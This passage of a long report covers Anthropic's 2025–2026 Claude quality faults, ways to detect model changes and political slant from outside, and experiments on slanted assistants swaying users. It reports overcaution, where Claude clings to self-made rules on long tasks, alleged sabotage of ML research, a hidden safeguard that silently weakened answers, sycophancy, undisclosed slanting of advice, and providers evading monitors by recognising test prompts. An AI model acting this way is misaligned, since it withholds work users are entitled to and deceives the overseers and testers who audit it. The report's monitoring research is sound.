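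| Lower reasoning effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Lost reasoning | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Brevity instruction | Claude Code users | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

### Three server faults in one month

The routing error came first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Sonnet 4, the middle-sized Claude model, began going to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished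 on its own platforms on 16 September.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began causing Claude to give unsuitable tokens a high probability. An answer to an English prompt might include a Thai greeting partway through, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault was in the step that picks each next token. Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and chooses among the likely ones. New code exposed an old flaw that sometimes removed the most likely candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the flaw, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

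Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. On 9 September, Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults as resolved. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

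### Why a fault in a few requests is hard to see

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people each send 20 messages, and 0.8% of the messages go to a wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about 15% of the people get at least one bad answer, usually only one, and most of them will put it down to chance. If the routing is perfectly sticky, 80 people get 20 bad answers each and everyone else gets none. Those 80 will be sure that Claude has got worse, though almost everyone they ask will disagree.

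About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others. The risk also depended on where people bought access. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests went to the wrong servers, so a developer there had almost no chance of encountering the problem.

The company can also miss such a fault if it looks only at average scores. Suppose a correct server gets 80% of test questions right and a wrong one gets 40%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, because the score on a 500-question test typically varies by nearly two points by chance. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by more than six points, which would be hard to miss if the test questions were routed the same way as users' messages. Anthropic was not yet running its quality tests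 continuously on the live service.

The company also had some reason to doubt the complaints. People often say that a model has declined when it hasn't, as Willison observed on 30 August in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. His note concerned a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1 that Anthropic had just admitted. The dates of that fault match those of the stray characters, which kept appearing in Sonnet 4 for another five days. Three faults with different symptoms, on different models and hardware, produced complaints with no obvious common cause.

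### Privacy and the missing conversations

Anthropic's internal rules limit when staff may read users' conversations, especially ones that nobody has sent in as feedback. These rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

A few reported conversations can help a lot, as an exchange in spring 2026 showed. A user gave Anthropic the reference numbers of five sessions, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, read them all. He found that Claude had done no reasoning before the turns in which it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with extensive reasoning were correct. He could also rule out a lower effort setting, which many users blamed at the time, because this user's sessions had been set to high.

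If a model had a political slant, this route would produce a biased sample, because people send in answers they think are wrong. Engineers would mostly see conversations from users who had already recognised the slant. Relaxing the privacy rules would help investigators, but people tell chatbots about their health, politics and employers, so letting company staff browse these conversations would create another danger. Anthropic promised tools for investigating complaints "without sacrificing user privacy", which seems the better course if the tools work.

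### Claude Code in spring 2026

The 2026 episode began on 4 March, when Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model reasons before acting. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that, in its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting.

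Anthropic had announced this change in a dialog box, so its engineers did not have to search for the cause, but they were slow to accept that it was a mistake. In early April, Cherny, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, still defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. One person replied that they had not known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic added more notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium until the company restored the old default on 7 April.

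The fault shipped on 26 March was accidental. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

Anthropic called this a corner case, but it was routine for Willison (2026), who reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* having 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time in stale sessions than in new ones. If a condition is rare across all users but normal for one person, that person will see the fault all day while most colleagues never see it.

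Then on 16 April, alongside the new Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not name the test, and a result on one test out of many is weak evidence of how much the typical user was affected.

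Outside measurements differed widely. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of its tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things, and Veracode compared models, not Claude Code before and after the changes. A manager who read both results could reasonably have concluded either that Claude had become much worse or that it had not changed.

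The most thorough complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reported that on 2 April Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. The analysis showed Claude reading fewer files before it edited code, a change that *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) dates to late February and early March. Cherny replied that part of the evidence was misleading because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning in February, so saved sessions could make it look as if the model had stopped reasoning.

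That objection is partly persuasive, but it doesn't explain the change in how Claude edited files. The decline Laurenzo reported also began before 4 March, the date of the earliest cause in Anthropic's postmortem. On 9 February, Anthropic had begun letting Opus 4.6 decide for itself how long to reason, and Cherny suspected that this feature contributed to the invented details in the five sessions. The postmortem doesn't list it as a cause, so Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete.

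### Why it happened again

After the 2025 episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live service and better debugging tools. It also added a check for unexpected characters. These measures may well have worked where they applied. In 2026 the company could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were sound. But the new faults were in Claude Code, a separate program that controls what is sent to the model, so a test of the API would have passed even while Claude Code was discarding the model's reasoning.

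The idle-session fault in Claude Code got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Many employees were using an internal version of the program. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers made the fault harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

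Commercial pressure probably contributed too. All three changes in 2026 reduced how much text the model had to process or write. Anthropic said it wanted shorter waits and lower usage for customers, and it denies ever degrading its models to cope with demand. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing power, and it admitted to Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. The changes would make sense whether the aim was to help customers or to save computing power. A company that keeps looking for savings will keep making such changes, and some will turn out badly.

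Some faults lasted for weeks, but Thariq, of the Claude Code team, wrote that the team rolled back a fault introduced on 26 January 2026 two days later, "as soon as we found it".

After the spring, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, run broad tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported one Reddit user's claim that the prompt still contained brevity instructions after the announced withdrawal. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the word limits that Anthropic said it had withdrawn, so both accounts could be true.

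Anthropic is also relying on AI reviewers. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and related code, it found the idle-session fault, which Opus 4.6 had missed. By October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). There is no evidence that this caused the spring faults. But one of the 2025 faults surfaced because engineers misunderstood what an old workaround was doing, and fewer people may now remember such details.

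### A hidden limit on one subject

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately weakened the model on one subject by adding safeguards against using it to develop competing frontier models. If a request involved topics such as large-scale training systems, the safeguards would make the answer less effective, and the user would not be told. They could do this by rewriting the request or altering the model's internal activity. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, records Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

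People learned of the limits from Anthropic's own documentation and objected within a day. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on 10 June. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported the company's retreat the next morning, and a changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision. Requests that trigger the safeguards now go visibly to an older model. If Anthropic had not published the policy, a handful of researchers would have received poor answers to about three requests in 10,000, on difficult problems where poor answers are common anyway.

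In November, a similar suspicion arose with no document to settle it. Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and former Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, replied that the company does not degrade answers about such research when it serves them, but that it had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). He attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude clings to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

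Some users pressed Claude until it confessed, but this proves little because a model under pressure will often agree with an accusation. Xinya Du ran an experiment instead. After Du corrected the experiment, the gap it measured shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026). A gap of that size could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

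### Slant that reaches only some people

A slant confined to one subject, region or group would be diluted in the overall average, as Claude's faults were. If an assistant's answers shift by ten percentage points for 1% of its users, the average across all users moves by a tenth of a point. To detect the shift, the company would need a reason to examine that 1% separately. Outside researchers who test chatbots face the same difficulty, because a test account in California will not show what people in Poland are getting.

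A regional slant might be harder to notice than the routing error. The routing error gave neighbours different answers, so some of them argued about whether Claude had got worse. If an assistant slanted its answers about a national election only for people in that country, those who compared answers would find them much the same. People abroad would get unslanted answers, but they would seldom ask about the election. A slant aimed at a group with shared political views would also be hard to notice, since its members talk mostly to one another and may like the answers.

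Claude's faults were also problems of quality, which users have every reason to report. A programmer whose code stops working knows that something is wrong, loses time and money, and may have thousands of saved sessions as evidence. A slanted account of a pension reform causes no such obvious failure, so the weeks that Anthropic needed are better treated as a minimum for a subtle slant. A crude slant could well be noticed sooner, as Grok's was.

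## Testing from outside whether a model has changed or become slanted

When some of Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, most users had only their own impressions to judge by. Researchers have developed tests that outsiders can run on a company's model. Testing whether a model has changed at all has become very cheap, but testing whether its answers have moved towards one side of a dispute takes far more data. Both tests are needed, because a model can change a great deal without becoming slanted, and a test for change will miss a slant that has been there since the model's release.

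Interest in such tests grew after 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models had got better at some tasks and worse at others. OpenAI had openly labelled the releases as different versions, so the study showed how much an update can change a model, not that the company had updated its models in secret.

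### Detecting any change from a single token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one. Some providers report the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These numbers are much more informative than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 62% to 58%, the model will usually still pick it, but its log probability falls from −0.48 to −0.54.

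In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that sends the model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. The prompt doesn't need to relate to the change the researchers are looking for, because training usually alters all of a model's weights, and new weights shift the probabilities after almost any prompt.

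The readings vary a little even when the model stays the same. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic, as does the type of chip. A single reading therefore proves nothing. The researchers take several readings in each of two periods, average them for each token and calculate how far apart the averages are:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

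Here n is the number of different tokens in the readings, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods. If a token is missing from a reading, the researchers fill in the lowest log probability in that reading, since the missing value can't be higher.

Suppose only two tokens appear. One averages −0.50 in the first week and −0.62 in the second, while the other goes from −2.00 to −1.90. The differences are 0.12 and 0.10, so S is 0.11. The tester uses a permutation test to check whether ordinary variation could produce a gap that large. This involves pooling the readings from both weeks, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups of the original size and recalculating S. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.11, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something changed between the two weeks.

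Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models to find out how small a change the method could catch. They trained some versions on between one and 512 extra conversations, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

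Log probability tracking scored 0.915 overall. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one small adjustment to the weights after one training conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation and changes the weights much less.

Using this method to check one endpoint (a model as served by one provider) every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. On the same schedule, Model Equality Testing, which compares the wording of longer answers, would cost $146, and running a set of 100 algebra questions would cost $332.

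The researchers could therefore check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open models, which people might expect to stay fixed because their weights are public. xAI had one suspected change, on Grok 4, and OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly.

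No provider confirmed any of these changes, but if anything the count is probably too low. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule was much stricter than the one they used in the laboratory, so they probably would not have reported a single step of fine-tuning. They also compared each day only with the day before, so they could have missed a series of small changes.

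An alarm also doesn't reveal its cause, since new weights, new chips or a revised system prompt can set it off. Even so, this monitor would probably have missed the slants in Grok's replies on X in May and July 2025. xAI attributed them to the reply bot's instructions, which API developers don't get.

### Detecting change from text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, returned log probabilities. An outsider can test the rest only by examining the text they generate.

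Outside testers can compare writing style. Dima and colleagues had several models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They compared batches of text using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which covers the whole distribution of a feature and so can detect a difference even when the averages match. They could tell models apart by these features. But they generated 2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model, and those models probably differed more than successive versions of one assistant do.

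They also explored whether the method could detect a hidden instruction that shifts the overall mood of a model's answers while each one looks normal. A subtle slant would work in much the same way.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a much cheaper way to detect model changes from text replies. It uses temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so most prompts get the same reply every time, and a small change to the model usually doesn't alter it. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the server's arithmetic decide between them, so the reply varies. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same reply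 every time.

The researchers find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping the ones that get more than one reply. They found at least one on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. To check for a change, they send five border inputs three times each. Three identical replies to one of these prompts are weak evidence of a change, since two evenly tied tokens would produce them a quarter of the time by chance. All five prompts would do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

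| Method | What the tester needs | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One-token replies to five prompts at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | Longer replies to a set of prompts | 0.88 | $67 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
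| Algebra questions | Short replies to 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The figures for border inputs and for Model Equality Testing at temperature zero come from the 2026 study. That study used more models and a wider range of changes, so the AUC scores are only roughly comparable, but the difference in cost is too large for this to matter much.

Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to test 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms that one of these happened on 29 January, when the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one.

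Border inputs are of little use for testing assistants in the form most people use, because the main chatbot apps don't let users set the temperature. Even through an API, some providers hide the model's reasoning, so the tester can't see the first token the model writes.

### How many answers a test for slant needs

A test for slant has to judge which side each answer favours, and one answer supplies very little information. Suppose half of an assistant's answers on a disputed subject favour one side, and an update raises the share to 52%. The number of answers a tester needs from each version is roughly:

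n = 7.85 × 2m(1 − m) / d²

Here d is the size of the shift, 0.02, and m is the midpoint between the two shares, 0.51. The constant 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. A 5% significance level means the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Statistical power of 80% means it detects a real shift of size d four times out of five. The standard values for these choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and squaring their sum before rounding gives 7.85.

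The test needs about 9,800 answers each from the old and new versions. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many answers.

These numbers are manageable through an API but much less so through an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the apps or triggering their bot defences. The last column below assumes that pace, day and night.

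| Shift from 50% | Answers needed per version | Time to collect them through an app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 33 days |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 8 days |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 31 hours |
| 10 points | 390 | 8 hours |

The flattering version of GPT-4o was public for about four days. In that time, a tester working at this pace could have detected a political shift of ten or even five points, but not two.

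To tell whether a model has changed, a tester needs answers from the previous version, and app users can't go back to it. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) gives this as one reason to ask the same questions every day or week instead of waiting for a complaint.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If a model nearly always takes the same side on a particular question, asking it ten times provides little more information than asking once. Testers therefore need many different questions on each subject. Asking both versions the same questions can make the comparison more precise, but the result may then apply only to those questions, not to the whole subject.

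A small test can easily miss a real slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative answers to +100 for the most liberal. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so widely that the result was not statistically significant. With that much variation, 20 scenarios give an 80% chance of detecting a lean only if it is at least about 19 points. Detecting a lean of 7.8 points with the same reliability would take roughly 120 scenarios, so the study leaves open whether Grok leaned right.

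### What makes a slant harder to find

So far the tester has known which subject to examine. If the slant could be in any of 20 subjects, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time when nothing had changed. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a two-point shift then takes about 18,700 answers on each subject, or some 373,000 for all 20.

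Combining the subjects into one large test usually makes a slant harder to detect. A ten-point slant on one subject out of 20 moves the overall average by only half a point, and detecting that takes about 157,000 answers from each version. Testing the subjects separately, with the correction, takes about 740 answers on each, or 14,800 altogether, provided the slanted subject is on the list.

A slant that reaches only some users is diluted in the same way. If it reaches one user in ten and the tester samples users at random, the number of answers needed to detect a ten-point shift rises from 390 to about 39,200. A tester who knew which users were affected could avoid this by imitating them.

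Imitating them creates another problem, because assistants already adapt their answers to the person asking. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) added phrases such as "I am a Democrat" to questions about the election. Every model they examined was sensitive to these phrases to some degree, Gemini models most and GPT models least. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports another study, in which all 21 models shifted towards the user's views. A tester who finds that Democrats and Republicans get different answers therefore still has to work out whether the provider has slanted the assistant for one group or the model is just agreeing with each user.

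Long use can also change an assistant's answers. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Grok 4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after processing 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. Most tests start a new chat for every question, which keeps them consistent but misses such changes.

The judges who decide which side an answer favours can also make mistakes. If they choose the wrong side at random in one answer out of five, a two-point shift appears as 1.2 points, and detecting it takes about 27,000 answers from each version. Collecting more answers makes up for random mistakes, but it can't settle a disagreement about what neutral means. One judge may think a neutral answer gives both sides equal space, while another thinks this favours the side with weaker evidence. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to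 be truthful gave them a left-leaning bias, so critics could see greater accuracy as greater slant.

An AI model is a cheaper and more consistent judge, but its provider may update it too. A tester who scores the old answers with last year's judge and the new answers with this year's could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. The tester can avoid this by saving the old answers and scoring both sets with the same judge.

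### Political answers tracked over time

Several teams have compared the political answers of successive versions of ChatGPT. *“Turning right”?* used more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. All the versions scored as left-libertarian, but newer ones were statistically significantly further to the right. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* reports that the shift was already visible between two snapshots of GPT-3.5. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 4,000 answers from different GPT versions.

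However, questionnaires may not reliably show what users read. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, summarises earlier research showing that models take different positions when they can answer freely instead of choosing from a list. Their abstract positions also don't predict how they would vote in particular referendums. Most studies also use only one language and assume that the result holds in others. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, tested that assumption by giving three generations of models the Political Compass test in English and Spanish.

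Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Tunes*, used questions closer to what someone might ask a chatbot. They drew 200 questions from real changes in regulation and put them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics than others. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the models hedged more over time.

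Cen and colleagues ran a much larger study during the 2024 US election campaign. They wrote 573 questions, varied the wording to make more than 12,000, and put them to 12 models almost daily from July to November. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* puts the total at over 16 million responses. Some questions had answers that should not depend on the news, so a change in those answers probably came from the model or the software around it. The study found gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some jumps matched announced updates, but others had no known explanation. Most were mild, though they persisted across many questions.

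A model's refusals can change as well as its opinions. Metaxa and Engler's project AI Watchman asks models about hundreds of social issues every week. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1 appeared to refuse more questions related to Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to its earlier rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler think company policy may cause such changes but say their data can't prove it. Monthly testing could have missed the change in abortion refusals.

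### Apps and developer interfaces

The main gap in outside testing is that most of these tools query models through an API, while the public uses apps. The apps run an undisclosed snapshot with their own system prompt, memory and filters. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which deals with health advice, notes that researchers can imitate some of these settings through an API but can't fully reproduce the app.

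Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the API, within seconds of each other, with memory and chat history turned off. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Its results also agreed more often from one run to the next, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8% for the apps.

The difference was much larger on some tests, including one for sycophancy. That test gives the model two versions of a personal dispute, with right and wrong reversed in the second, and measures how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the app, so testing only the API would have badly underestimated how sycophantic the model was in the app.

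Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap between the apps and the API models by giving the API models publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts. This made the API models about as inconsistent as the apps but hardly affected their scores. The average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copied prompts may have been out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same weights, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

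API monitoring is still useful if a company updates the weights behind its app and its API at the same time. A cheap monitor could run continuously and trigger a fuller investigation when it detected a change, as Chauvin and colleagues propose. But it would miss changes made only to the app's system prompt, search or routing.

Testing the apps directly can reveal such changes. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev used the ordinary chat apps of Mistral, Google and Anthropic to ask for judgments on 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. Each model scored the actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, twice a day. Most judgments were stable, and for most of the models, waiting nearly a month changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot did. But Vasilyev also found three changes that left little or no trace in the apps:

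- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data. On those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested.
- On 27 September, Mistral's app renamed an option as part of a wider redesign. From that day on, the chatbot gave milder scores, was less confident and wrote comments three to four times as long.
- On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. It scored 8% to 14% of the presidential actions as having no material effect, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the published system prompt shows no change that would explain it.

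Vasilyev picked out the five unusual Opus days after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. Vasilyev therefore also compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

The Opus episode also shows how a test for slant can mislead. Scores averaged +2.65 for the Obama administration's actions and −2.95 for those of Trump's second term, across all the models and the whole month. When Opus became more cautious, its scores moved towards zero for every administration, which narrowed the gap between the two parties' scores. A tester who measured only that gap would have concluded that the model had moved to the right. Some of the rightward drift that Nogueira and colleagues found could have the same cause, since the models in their study also hedged more over time. Testers can check for this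 by counting neutral answers separately from those that favour each side.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test questions, especially one-token requests, and answer them with the old model. If caught, it would probably suffer more than if it had announced the update. Providers can also make testing more expensive without meaning to hide anything. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

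Testers face legal limits as well. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine AI companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Some apps' terms may also forbid the automated browsing that Wang and colleagues relied on. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

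## Experiments on whether slanted assistants change minds and whether people notice

External tests can show that an assistant's answers have become slanted, but not whether they change readers' views. To find that out, researchers deliberately slant an assistant, give it to randomly chosen people, and compare their opinions with those of people who used an ordinary version or none. Opinions usually move towards the slant, and many participants don't notice it. However, in one experiment where people used an assistant with a hidden slant for eight weeks, the effect was very small.

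### Partisan chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. They slanted the chatbots by adding hidden text to each message sent to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and didn't mention bias to participants.

In one task, participants used a conservative, liberal or neutral chatbot to learn about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive.

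In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services, then revised the plan after getting the chatbot's comments. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans with the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

The three chatbots used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. For instance, the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Someone checking such answers for false statements might find none.

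On topics that liberals tend to support, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so the liberal chatbot had little additional effect. Participants had to exchange at least three messages on a subject the researchers had chosen, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

### Suggestions while people write

An assistant can influence people through writing suggestions as well as answers. In an early experiment, published as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations in grey text from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People who saw suggestions in favour of social media were about twice as likely as those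 who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society.

Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. That is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 58% of it.

Several of the same researchers later repeated the test with newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments, which were led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing, and the autocomplete suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The roughly 30% of participants who accepted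 none of the suggestions also shifted their opinions.

In the second experiment, the team recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, which Jakesch's team had not done. The topics included the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

The assistants in these experiments were strongly slanted. In Jakesch's experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. An update that raised the share of an assistant's answers favouring one side from 50% to 60% would expose users to a much weaker slant.

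### Summaries, advice and shopping

AI summaries at the top of search results are shorter than a conversation, and people may read them without asking for them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search pages on four disputed health topics to 2,004 people. Each page had a summary stressing benefits, a summary stressing harms, or no summary. Either kind of summary moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation towards its side, compared with no summary. Switching from one kind to the other would therefore move attitudes by about half a standard deviation. Support for related policies fell after summaries of harms but did not clearly rise after summaries of benefits.

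*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of 278 people, tested AI summaries of product reviews. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, and people often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

A summary can also tilt what people read by leaving things out. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), an audit of news summaries, found them less politically biased than the original articles. But the browsers toned down articles favourable to Republicans much more strongly than those favourable to Democrats. Someone who read only the summaries could therefore miss more of the Republican case than the Democratic one, even if each summary was more neutral than its source. The audit did not measure readers' opinions.

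Ordinary models can slant their advice without being told to. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose sides on 220 questions with no correct answer. Then, in new conversations, they asked for help with the same questions as a user who leaned one way. The replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's chosen side, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own.

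On public policy, Grok 4.6 pushed its own side, three models mostly took the user's side, and two usually gave no verdict. But when the researchers openly asked for the best case for a given side, all six argued either side equally well. A company that tested its model only with such requests would miss the slant in the model's advice.

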